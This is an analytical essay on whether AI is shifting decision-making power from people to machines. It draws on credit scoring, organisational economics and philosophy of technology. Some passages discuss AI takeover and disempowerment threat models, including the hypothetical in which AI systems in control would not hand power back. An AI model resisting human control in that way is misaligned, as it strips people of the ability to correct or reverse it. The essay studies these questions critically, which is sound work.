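# Is AI Progress Shifting Decision-Making Power from Humans to Machines?

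## What would count as a transfer of decision-making power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly take part in decisions that people used to make alone. Software agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, chatbots advise people on personal choices, and predictive models recommend actions to officials, doctors and military commanders. Some researchers fear that people are losing power as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their labour and thinking, even if no machine seizes control. The same developments could also be described as people delegating some decisions that they can take back. Choosing between these descriptions requires defining what counts as a transfer of power.

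Capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, is a poor guide to whether it has gained decision-making power. AI systems play games such as chess far better than any person, as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, but chess programs don't govern anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs all day without supervision.

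In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an approval procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil that separates what an AI agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permissions. They then decide how much it may do, based on the risk, the company's readiness to answer for mistakes and the chance of undoing them. Human staff work under similar rules, often needing approval for tasks they could easily do alone. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, so a rising score need not mean that anyone has handed over a decision. Power also doesn't require much capability, since a crude credit score that a bank follows has more power over borrowers than an excellent one that the bank ignores.

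### Five stages of a decision

It helps to split a decision into five stages: setting the agenda, generating options, choosing, executing the choice and reviewing it afterwards. People tend to picture only the choice, when somebody says yes or signs. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that organisations often separate initiating and implementing a decision from ratifying and monitoring it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division for automation, in which designers can automate acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action or carrying the action out.

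At an imaginary bank, software sets the agenda for lending: marketing software picks which customers receive a loan offer, and a filter turns away some applicants before any employee opens their files. Pricing software then puts forward two loan sizes and two interest rates, but not the smaller loan with a guarantor that an experienced lender might have suggested. A loan officer sees a credit score and a recommendation on a screen, and approves or declines. The bank's systems pay out the money or send the refusal letter. Months later, other software selects loans for review. The bank's records show which of its loans went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

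The officer's signature covers only the third stage. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), uses the term "agenda control" for the machine's part in the first two. The AI system shapes the options that people see, even though it doesn't make the final decision. People rarely notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it.

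At the choosing stage, too, whoever signs off on a decision may not be the one who made it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a real case of this kind, involving a loan. A lender had refused credit to a German consumer, "OQ" in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the agency told her that her score was 85.96 per cent but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders it contracted with made the actual decisions.

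In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges rejected that defence. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the judges held, producing the score is itself a decision. They also saw a gap in accountability that would open if they ruled otherwise. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. (The EU's AI Act separately classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, though the trade association Leaseurope reports that lawmakers have agreed to put off the rules for such systems, once due in August 2026.)

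Genicot points out that, under the ruling, the same score can be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone and an input at a bank that weighs it among other things. This seems to describe power accurately, but it is awkward for lawyers because the agency has to know its duties before it knows how a bank will use the score.

### Power as a difference to the outcome

A party has power over an outcome to the extent that the outcome would differ if that party had chosen otherwise. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Bales follows in describing one person's power over another as the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. In the loan example, the score has power if changing it, with the applicant kept the same, would change the bank's answer. If changing the officer's opinion of the applicant, with the score kept the same, would not change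 the answer, the officer has no power over it, even if the officer signs the decision. The machine does not need to "choose" in any rich sense, as long as its output could have been different.

Under this definition, agreement between a person and a machine shows very little about which of them holds power. An officer who would have refused the same applicants without the machine, and would have prevailed in a dispute with it, has lost no power. Cases where the two disagree are more informative.

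The definition is awkward in some cases. If the score and a separate fraud check would each have blocked the loan, changing either one alone would not have changed the outcome, so neither appears to have had any power. Several parties can also hold power over the same outcome. Both the manager who set the cut-off and the people who built the scoring model could have changed OQ's result. Formulas for power handle some of these problems by counting across many possible situations instead of one.

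Economists have a vocabulary for the officer who signs but does not decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a principal (a chief executive, say) and an agent (a division manager) face several projects that look alike at first. By putting in effort, the agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e, and the principal learns it with probability E. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind pick could be disastrous and the agent's favourite gives her, on average, some positive fraction α of her best possible profit B. Her expected payoff is

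EB + (1 − E)eαB,

minus the cost of her own effort. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose a bank manager properly examines one file in ten and a scoring system has a usable assessment of nine in ten. The system then has real authority over 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the files, even though the manager's job description hasn't changed. She could still overrule the system on any file, but she refrains because overruling it without information would be worse. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that push organisations in this direction, among them overload, urgent deadlines and a requirement that several superiors agree before any of them steps in.

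The model fits machines imperfectly. Its agents are people with careers and perks to protect. A scoring system has neither, so any gap between its recommendations and the bank's interests must have another source, perhaps the data its makers used or the interests of the firm that sells it. The model also takes α as given. A real manager who has stopped reading files cannot easily notice that α has fallen, and may keep accepting recommendations after this has stopped being a sensible way to save effort.

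### Delegation, dependence and disempowerment

Delegation here means letting another party decide while keeping the right to take the decision back. Aghion and Tirole use the word more strongly, to mean that the principal gives up the right to overrule. A bank that lets software approve small loans, but could stop next month, has delegated in the first sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

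Influence is weaker than decision-making power. An officer who reads the score, talks to the applicant and sometimes changes her mind is influenced by the score, but she still makes the decision. Dependence is about what would happen if the machine were removed. A bank that has dismissed its underwriters depends on its software even if managers overrule it every day. Dependence alone doesn't give a machine power, just as a pilot's dependence on the engines doesn't let them determine where the plane goes.

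Domination is illegitimate power over others. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show why legitimacy matters. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that this ability is enough for domination, so a kind ruler who could interfere at will but never does still dominates people.

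Besides domination, Bales distinguishes two other forms of human disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, including their ability to get food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it can occur with almost no incapacitation. Bales imagines people keeping the Earth and living well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, which would leave humanity disenfranchised on the largest scale.

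Bales uses these distinctions to show that people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it. Power over others is always held over someone, but a person can gain power to do things without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while patients gain years of life. Machines could likewise become much more powerful without disempowering people, unless they acquire that power by taking scarce resources or use it against human interests. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment becomes likely mainly if AI systems pursue vast, open-ended goals, and he finds the existing arguments that they will do so speculative. However, he considers only takeover by systems that actively seek power. He sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together produce the same result, though that possibility is much closer to the case of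 the bank.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want and leave the machine's powers until later. Much writing on "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues define control instead as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it.) Control in this sense has four requirements:

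- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts of the system whose goals do not pull against the whole.

Nothing on the list requires people to direct the AI systems, so people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without doing so. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if forgers flood the courts with AI-generated evidence, judges lose control over the finding of facts. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a particular party and level. A bank's board is in control of lending if it sets a target for defaults and hits it, but the loan officer may not be. OQ, who could not find out why the lender had refused her, was not in control either.

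This account is in tension with Pettit's. Suppose people keep getting what they want only because powerful AI systems happen to let them. Pettit would call this domination, but under Chin and colleagues' definition people might still be in control. The definition excludes this case only if success that depends on another's permission does not count as "reliable", and Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of that word to context. So it makes sense to ask both whether people still get what they aim for and whether they could do anything about it if they no longer did.

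### Four tests

A transfer of power from people to machines has to meet four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. If an arrangement fails the first, the machine has influence at most. If it fails the second or third, people have delegated power that they can still take back. If it fails the fourth, power has moved from some people to others.

1. The machine's output settles outcomes. With the facts of the case held fixed, a different output would have led to a different result. SCHUFA's scores meet this condition at lenders that refuse nearly everyone below a threshold, and fail it at a lender that treats them as one consideration among many.

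2. People cannot overrule the output, or in practice do not. RAND's Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide a range of decisions the system handles. A low override rate is ambiguous taken alone, because an excellent system and an inattentive reviewer produce the same figure. Cases in which the recommendation was wrong can tell them apart.

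3. The arrangement is hard to reverse. This differs from the question of whether one action can be undone, which, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, depends on the action and the cost of rolling it back, whoever authorised it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to stored software code, which programmers can revert, with commands to a chemical plant, which nobody can recall. A bank might reverse any single refusal with a phone call and still be unable to go back to lending without scores. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a shift could become permanent: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing the systems might cost too much. The first presupposes machines that already rule. Lost skills and high costs could trap an ordinary bank.

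4. The power has not simply gone to other people. Somebody built the scoring model, somebody at the bank chose the cut-off, and either could have changed OQ's result. The officer at the counter may have lost real authority, and OQ certainly faced a decision that she could not question, but the credit agency and the bank's management held the power that the two of them lacked. For the machine itself to hold it, the agency and the management would also have to be unable, or in practice unwilling, to change what the score settles.

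## How philosophers explain technology that escapes human direction

People can lose power over a decision without any other person or machine gaining it. Philosophers of technology have long debated whether whole societies can lose control of their technology in this way, so that nobody decides how it develops. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2020), in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, distinguishes three views. The first is that technology is an autonomous force that determines how society develops. The second is that technology is a human product that people shape according to their interests and values. The third is that technology and society evolve together and neither determines the other. These views also circulate among politicians, journalists and engineers, and van de Poel thinks they affect which developments people regard as open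 to choice.

### Technology as an autonomous force

The autonomy view assumes that technology develops by its own laws, which leave little or no room for human choice, and that its effects on society are deterministic. Both enthusiasts and pessimists hold this view. Van de Poel finds it when governments and companies describe AI as inescapable and call for large investments to keep competitors from overtaking them, which helps make the forecast come true. He also finds it in Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, and in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. He says such warnings may alert people early but offer few ideas for improving AI. That seems unfair to Bostrom, who proposes ways to confine such machines and give them human values, which would make little sense if he really believed that technology was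 autonomous.

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul made the best-known case for the autonomy view in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have worked out rationally and that are as efficient as possible for their time. Technique therefore includes methods of advertising, policing and teaching as well as engineering.

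*Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that Ellul thought earlier societies kept their techniques within limits. In his account, people applied techniques in only a few areas of life, rarely tried to perfect them and adopted few from other societies, so they could follow custom in deciding when to use them. His explanation of how modern societies lost those limits doesn't require any machine to have a will.

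Ellul argued that once people compare two methods, they adopt the more efficient one, and have no more to decide than whether four is greater than three. When a method succeeds, people apply it more widely, and it creates problems that only further methods seem able to solve. In Heystee's example from AI, earlier technology produced ever more data, engineers developed image recognition and language processing to handle it, and these now cause problems of their own. Methods also come to depend on one another. Productive machines needed commercial methods to sell their output and workers who lived in cities, and the cities needed planning and mass entertainment. People therefore can't easily keep the techniques they like and drop the rest. Ellul thought that no society could have reached nuclear power without first developing the atomic bomb.

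Suppose a loan officer likes to give a second chance to applicants who have recently lost a job. The bank compares its officers by default rates and processing times, finds that this one does badly on both, and replaces the officer's discretion with a score. The comparison doesn't measure the value of second chances, so the bank stops giving them without anyone having argued against them. A competitor that runs the same comparison will get the same result. Ellul calls technique autonomous when this happens throughout society, because people then judge techniques by technical standards alone and no longer accept a moral objection as a reason to stop using one.

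Ellul often writes as if technique itself wanted and did things. Heystee warns against taking this literally, since technique exists only in what people and their machines do.

Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, point out that people constantly justify technical projects in the name of efficiency, even though technological societies produce many failures, such as Betamax video and quadraphonic sound. They compare technology to a ratchet, since each investment makes withdrawal harder. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms, which threatened the samurai order, and succeeded while the country was isolated. In the nineteenth century, when foreign powers looked dangerous, Japan resumed making guns. Hanks and Hanks take this as evidence of a general tendency towards technical progress. But a simpler explanation fits at least as well, that states arm themselves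 when they fear other states. Ellul couldn't accept that as the basic explanation, because he held that politics and economics follow technique.

Environmental law is an obvious counterexample to Ellul's view that nobody controls technology. After Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, American campaigners won a Clean Air Act and an Environmental Protection Agency. Hanks and Hanks defend Ellul by arguing that people can change particular technologies, but only within a larger system that no individual or group controls. Ellul drew the same distinction in an essay he sent to a conference, where participants disputed it, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*.

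The distinction protects Ellul's theory but makes it hard to say what would count against it. For example, power stations can meet clean-air rules by fitting scrubbers to their chimneys, so a follower of Ellul can count the law itself as more technique. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) makes a similar complaint in *Autonomous Technology*. Planning and public opinion might restrain technique, but Ellul treats both as products of it, and Winner concludes that no evidence could refute Ellul.

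Ellul's reliance on efficiency is also a weak point. *In and Out of Control*, a philosophical paper on Ellul, accepts that technical processes may expand by themselves and escape control, but finds no grounds for claiming that they prescribe a particular set of values. Efficiency is output per unit of input, and somebody has to choose which output to count. A bank can use the same scoring methods to earn the most profit, or to lend to as many poor households as it can without going bankrupt. If banks stop giving borrowers second chances, the search for efficiency explains this only in combination with what the banks chose to measure.

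### Technology as a human product

The human-product view holds that people make technology and could make it differently, that different designs carry different values, and that society can shape new technologies to suit its own values. Van de Poel names Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" as one of the view's earliest and strongest statements. His example for AI is the 2019 guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group, which set out four principles for developers: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. He thinks this approach has proved more useful than the autonomy view for governing AI, and it does at least identify actions that designers and regulators can take.

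Much of the historical evidence comes from social constructivists, a school of sociologists and historians who study how groups influence technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the nineteenth-century competition between a bicycle with a large front wheel and the design that later became standard. According to Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, they found that the modern design won because people began to see the bicycle as transport and no longer as sporting equipment, not because of an internal drive for efficiency. In Bijker's general model, different groups interpret a device differently, each interpretation suggests its own line of development, and technology follows the interpretation that prevails. On this account, people do choose among paths of development, even if they are scattered and never meet.

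The bicycle is good evidence that efficiency alone does not determine which designs succeed, but it is weaker evidence against Ellul. Son replies that Ellul's claim concerns the whole technological system, with all its unintended consequences, so the history of one device does not bear on it. The residents of a town may choose freely between two kinds of bicycle and still have no say in how far their lives depend on engineered transport. This defence again makes the claim hard to test, because evidence about the whole system is scarce. The constructivist account also has a gap, since van de Poel notes that Bijker's model does not treat what engineers know or can build at a given time as an independent factor.

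Critics also object that describing technology as autonomous hides the people responsible for it. *Technology: Autonomous Or Neutral* (1990) makes the same objection to the opposing view that technology is a neutral tool. On either view, scientists and engineers bear little blame for their inventions, because either technology obeys blind laws of its own or only its users control what it does. SCHUFA relied on the neutral-tool view when it told OQ that the lenders made the actual decisions.

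Nuclear power illustrates the critics' point. In 1957, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what operators would have to pay after an accident. Hanks and Hanks say that full insurance would otherwise have been prohibitively expensive, and they cite the act as a case in which large technologies, tied to powerful institutions, override social resistance. But identifiable politicians chose to vote for the act originally and each time Congress renewed it, including in 2005.

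Van de Poel thinks supporters of the human-product view overlook two problems. First, AI may be much harder to control than they hope, because it promises economic and military advantages and some governments care less than others about developing it responsibly. Second, supporters may underestimate how much AI will surprise people. Some systems learn from their surroundings in unpredictable ways, and AI may disrupt the ideas of agency and responsibility that its designers are supposed to protect.

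### Technology and society evolving together

Van de Poel prefers the co-evolutionary view. On this view, people influence technology, but some aspects of it are very hard to change, and new technology has consequences nobody foresaw or intended. This difficulty is at least partly social, because complex organisations, economic considerations and powerful interests help keep a technology in place. Together, these claims lead to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. Society can't simply consult its values either, because these change as people live with new technology. Van de Poel therefore wants society to introduce AI gradually, starting with small, guided trials from which people can learn, much as doctors test a new drug before they prescribe it widely.

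He prefers co-evolution because it can absorb the insights of the other two views and because he considers it more accurate, though he admits that this greater accuracy is hard to demonstrate. The difficulty matters because a theory in which people can sometimes steer technology and sometimes cannot will fit almost any history unless it also specifies what stops them.

Van de Poel classifies Winner's book under the human-product view because Winner traces the apparent autonomy of technology to mistaken ideas about it. But Winner also writes that the line between appearance and reality sometimes blurs completely, and the mechanisms he describes are hard to change and partly social, like those van de Poel has in mind.

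Political scientists usually ask who governs. Winner thinks this question is important but incomplete, because it directs attention only to people and groups in high positions. He also asks what governs, meaning whether an advanced technological society has requirements that bind its leaders, whoever they are.

The technological imperative is the requirement that anyone who chooses a means to some result must also supply everything that means needs in order to work. In Winner's words, "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts that did not exist before surgeons learned to perform them. These are ordinary practical demands, and Winner compares having a technology to having a child. But the requirements often become clear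 only after the choice, so a society can freely choose cars and then have to make enormous investments that it never chose and might have wanted to avoid.

The imperative is conditional, so people can escape it by giving up either the means or the aim it serves. But once survival depends on a technology, as it does with electricity, anyone who proposes doing either looks malicious or mad. Winner thinks this moral pressure gives the imperative much of its force.

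In his second mechanism, reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to match the available means. In the 1970s, American pupils sat College Entrance Examination Board tests that were marked by computer and could measure only what a pupil could show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. Many pupils spent most of their time in the final school year practising for these tests, and an official of the testing organisation passed on teachers' warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it. The schools had narrowed their aims to what the tests measured, although nobody had decided that writing mattered less.

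Winner finds the same process in large organisations. After the moon landings, the American space agency NASA proposed a series of new projects, from a space shuttle to colonies on asteroids, and each time its basic argument was that the country should not break up the team. Other organisations, he says, control the markets or regulators that are supposed to control them, stimulate the demand they serve, or announce a crisis that only their expansion can solve. He offers this as a hypothesis with illustrations, and says he did not set out to test how common the process is. The illustrations can also be read as people pursuing their own interests, because by a "system" Winner means an organisation with people in it, and at NASA there were managers and contractors who stood to gain from the next mission.

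Winner takes the worry about hidden responsibility seriously, but he blames the way people organise large systems, not the way philosophers talk about them. After the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's defence presented him as an insignificant part of the army's vast machinery, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening. Winner remarks that both closeness to the killings and distance from them had become excuses.

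Winner's most telling case comes from August 1914. After ordering Germany's mobilisation, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The railway timetables had taken a year to prepare, and just one of the forty army corps needed 140 trains for its men, horses and guns and as many again for its supplies. The Kaiser seems to have been bound by the war plan. Yet Winner also reports evidence, from the historian Barbara Tuchman, that Germany could have halted the advance. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Kaiser had formal authority but his general staff had real authority. Only the staff knew what the railways could do, so the timetable bound the Kaiser as long as he took Moltke's word for it.

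Winner calls the problem "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". People sleepwalk into arrangements that shape their lives as much as any law. He calls the result technological drift, change whose combined effects nobody chose. Son reports that Winner, in a later reply to the constructivists, accepted that society produces all technologies and held that technology is only semi-autonomous, because people let it get out of control. It follows that people can contest it. Winner wants the people a technology will affect to take part in designing it, and he favours technologies that non-experts can understand, that are easy to alter and that create little dependence.

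He also proposes a method of inquiry that he calls epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines. A group agrees to stop using a technology for a while, without destroying it, and records the habits and needs this reveals. It then decides whether to take the technology back and in what form. For example, a bank could switch off its credit scores for a month to learn whether its officers can still lend without them. Winner calls the idea that people could take existing technology apart at will almost pure fantasy, and he concedes that his own proposals have a utopian ring.

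### Is technology already out of control?

Heystee draws on Ellul to argue that technology is already out of control, whereas Bostrom and organisations such as the Center for AI Safety warn that a future AI system might go rogue. Heystee calls technology out of control when it runs counter to human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back into line. If Ellul is right, technology meets this definition because modern society pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have deliberated about. Heystee avoids the word "rogue" because nobody is fighting the machines. Schools and workplaces teach people to value efficiency, and most people willingly help pursue it.

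Heystee argues that those who warn of rogue AI make three mistakes. They expect the danger to come from a particular machine, which engineers might confine or reprogram. They assume that people can still steer development to get the benefits without the harms. And they place the loss of control in the future. Heystee objects that these warnings lead people to believe they are in control for now, but does not dismiss the danger of a rogue system and defers to specialists on how likely it is.

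It is hard to show that technology runs counter to human interests if most people are content with it. Heystee answers that technological society has shaped what they want. Winner is more careful, and does not call the needs that advertisers create false, since people really do have them. He objects only that these needs do not arise independently of the organisations that profit from them, though he grants that people's wants have always depended on their surroundings. A want's origin in advertising is a reason to examine it, and one way to do that is to see whether it persists through a period of disconnection.

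Even if technology runs counter to human interests, the argument does not show that machines hold power. Heystee concedes that technique has no separate existence, that there is no machine to switch off, and that, as of 2023, no particular machine had defied people in a significant way. Nor does the search for efficiency produce an output, such as a credit score, that someone could vary while holding the rest of the case fixed. Heystee describes something closer to a loss of control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

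People may still hold this power collectively. In a hypothetical industry of fifty banks, every manager would rather keep human underwriters, but each bank adopts automatic scoring because the others would undercut it otherwise. No manager could have preserved the old system by refusing alone, and no scoring program decided that the industry should change. But the fifty managers together could have preserved it, and so could a legislature. Either would have been a decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. To show that nobody holds the power, Heystee would have to show that no such group exists or that its members could never agree. Heystee does neither, and acknowledges in a footnote that enough individuals making a stand could change the direction of society.

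This kind of pressure can still put machines in a position to decide. All fifty banks now have a program that scores loan applicants. Ellul's theory might explain why the banks bought these programs, but it doesn't establish whether a program decides any particular loan.

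## Why technology has unintended consequences and why control comes late

None of the fifty bank managers wanted human underwriting to disappear, yet all of them helped to end it. The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic analysis of how deliberate actions produce results that nobody planned, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He gave five reasons:

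- People act in ignorance, because finding out everything that bears on a decision takes time they may not have. Philo Farnsworth, who developed an early television tube, had only a dim idea of what television would mean for society.
- They misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cites a study in which more patients died after the introduction of a computerised system for doctors' orders. Its purpose was to reduce medical errors, but it did not perform in practice as people had expected.
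- An immediate interest can crowd out everything else. A factory owner who wants to get rid of waste cheaply may tip mercury into a brook without asking what will happen to the wildlife downstream.
- Basic values can also stop people from looking ahead, if they regard an action as a duty whatever it leads to. Merton took his example from Max Weber's study of Protestants whose religion told them to work hard and spend little. They grew rich, and their wealth undermined their austerity.
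- A public prediction can defeat itself. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the idea, workers organised, and their unions' bargaining slowed the impoverishment that Marx had predicted.

Merton wrote "unanticipated" in 1936, but he later used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and many social scientists have followed him. In an example from Andrews, a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness doesn't intend the drowsiness but does anticipate it, and tells the patient not to drive. The difference matters because ignorance and error explain why people fail to foresee a harm, but not why they go ahead when they do foresee it.

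### Technological drift

In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, a case Winner takes from a study by Pertti Pelto. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders then found that they could use snowmobiles to do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they stopped staying close to their animals through the winter. The reindeer went wild, and then only an organised drive of snowmobiles could corral them. The herds shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and their upkeep cost cash, and many families sold their animals and gave up herding, so a highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal.

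The Skolt herders knew what they were doing when they bought snowmobiles, which did make herding faster, but they did not choose the other effects. Winner's technological drift comes about in this way. People develop each technology with a narrow range of considerations in mind and keep control of each device, but nobody controls how the effects combine. A herder always decided when to start the engine and where to drive, but had no comparable control over what became of herding. Checking only whether people could switch their machines off would not have revealed this problem.

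If the stampedes lowered the reindeer's birth rate, that was a physical effect that didn't depend on what anyone intended, just as a pesticide in a brook harms wildlife whatever the farmer meant to do. Some physical effects are easy to trace, while others build up slowly from many sources. Families, however, left herding because each decided to sell. Winner argues that the language of cause and effect is not enough to describe such results, because they depend on the desires and choices of many people. People also choose how to use a new device. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, did not foresee what people would later do with them. To predict such effects, a forecaster would have to know how people will respond to options they don't yet have.

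The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought this was true of all action. In her account, which Winner quotes, an action has no natural boundary because it affects people who can act in turn, so "every reaction becomes a chain reaction". People can set some limits to protect themselves, but they cannot foresee where an action will lead. Its meaning becomes clear only when the chain of events is complete, which may never happen. Arendt believed that political action had largely vanished from modern life and that it was now scientists who started new processes, in nature as well as in society. In her view, they did so without the political tradition that might have taught them the limits of what they were doing.

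Arendt's account is too general to explain much about technology. The Athenian statesman Solon warned that nobody can tell how an action will end some 2,500 years before computers existed. Winner knows this, and he points out that many effects called unintended were foreseeable. People could have noticed that cities were getting louder and limited the noise before it endangered their health. Something other than the boundlessness of action must explain why nobody did.

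Winner's own explanation is that unintended consequences are "not not intended". Nobody aims at the harm, but the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent it. Winner sees more than carelessness in this, because innovators expect a successful technology to do more than they designed it for. They count on those unforeseen benefits, even if they never write them down, so they can't consistently insist on knowing every result beforehand. A world in which each invention accomplished only its stated purpose would be far poorer than ours. So people leave the outcome open, enjoy the pleasant surprises and accept the unpleasant ones as part of progress. Asking in advance what the computer would mean for civilised life, and planning its effects accordingly, would have gone against the way modern societies normally proceed.

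This seems right about why plans leave out possible harms, but Winner goes too far when he says that the surprises become part of people's intentions. Parents who let a child climb a tree accept the risk of a fall, and may be negligent in doing so, but they do not intend a fall in any sense. His account is also dated, since he wrote in 1977 that the idea of taking precautions with a new technology had until recently been almost unheard of. Andrews reports that European governments have since widely adopted precautionary rules, under which they consider whether to allow an innovation at all, though North American governments have not. How far planners ignore possible harms now depends on the country and the industry.

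Drift is also a problem for pluralism, a common theory of democracy. Pluralists such as Robert Dahl describe politics as a contest among groups that know their interests, organise around them and bargain. Winner objects that people harmed by a new technology often discover their interest only after the harm has taken hold. The Skolt families who would lose their herds, for example, could hardly have formed a pressure group when the schoolteacher went fishing. By the time people recognise their interest, they can ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits, but not for a different decision. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have gone.

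Other institutions act late for similar reasons. Andrews explains that an American court usually needs evidence of harm before it can make one party compensate another, and that legislators generally don't take up a problem until it has attracted headlines and organised advocates. Buyers in a market may ignore harms to other people.

Reformers in Winner's day wanted governments to fund research into the effects of new technologies and to tell people about interests they did not know they had. One report, whose contributors included the economist Herbert Simon, observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technological trend. Winner dismisses the programme as a patch on a faulty machine and doubts that more data will help. But an institution that made such a case could at least speak for people who don't yet know they will need representation. It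 would struggle to find enough evidence early on to persuade anyone.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out that difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument has four steps:

1. A new technology can still take many forms and few people depend on it, so changing it is cheap.
2. Its social effects are still unclear. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, they become evident only when people have built the technology, put it to use on a large scale and fitted it into social and economic life. A regulator who wants to act earlier cannot show enough harm to justify doing so.
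3. Widespread use eventually supplies the evidence.
4. By then people have invested in the technology and arranged other things around it, so changing it is expensive.

The same process therefore produces the knowledge that control requires and makes control harder. Collingridge's conclusion is more modest than some later versions of it. In a passage from his book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he describes late control as "costly and slow", but not impossible.

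The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a successful system's growing resistance to change. His theory concerns large systems such as electricity supply and airlines. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, describes these systems as complex networks of people and devices. The resistance is partly material and partly psychological. The Society Pages mentions money sunk in factories, the buildup of interconnected equipment, habit, and emotional investment in careers. For example, an engineer who has spent twenty years in coal power has reasons to defend it that are unrelated to whether it is still the best way to make electricity.

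Lock-in can make a technology hard to change even if nobody is attached to it. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a 1989 model of two competing technologies, A and B. In a simplified version, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them like A better by an amount d, and the other half like B better by the same amount. Each earlier buyer of a technology also adds r to its value, perhaps because more people can repair it. If n<sub>A</sub> people have bought A and n<sub>B</sub> have bought B, a buyer who likes A better will still choose B when

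r(n<sub>B</sub> − n<sub>A</sub>) > d.

Suppose d is 10 and r is 1. Once B leads by 11 buyers, even people who like A better choose B, and so does everyone after them. A could win in the same way. Until one technology has that lead, each new buyer moves the gap up or down by one at random, so one of them will eventually lead by 11. Which one wins depends on the order in which people happened to arrive.

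In the model, delay also makes intervention more expensive. A government could win back the next buyer who likes A with a subsidy of just over 1 when B leads by 11, but it would need a subsidy of more than 990 when B leads by 1,000. This assumes that buyers decide separately and that each new user adds as much value as the last. If buyers can all move together, the size of the lead matters much less. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night in 1967, after years of preparation, although no driver could have made the change alone.

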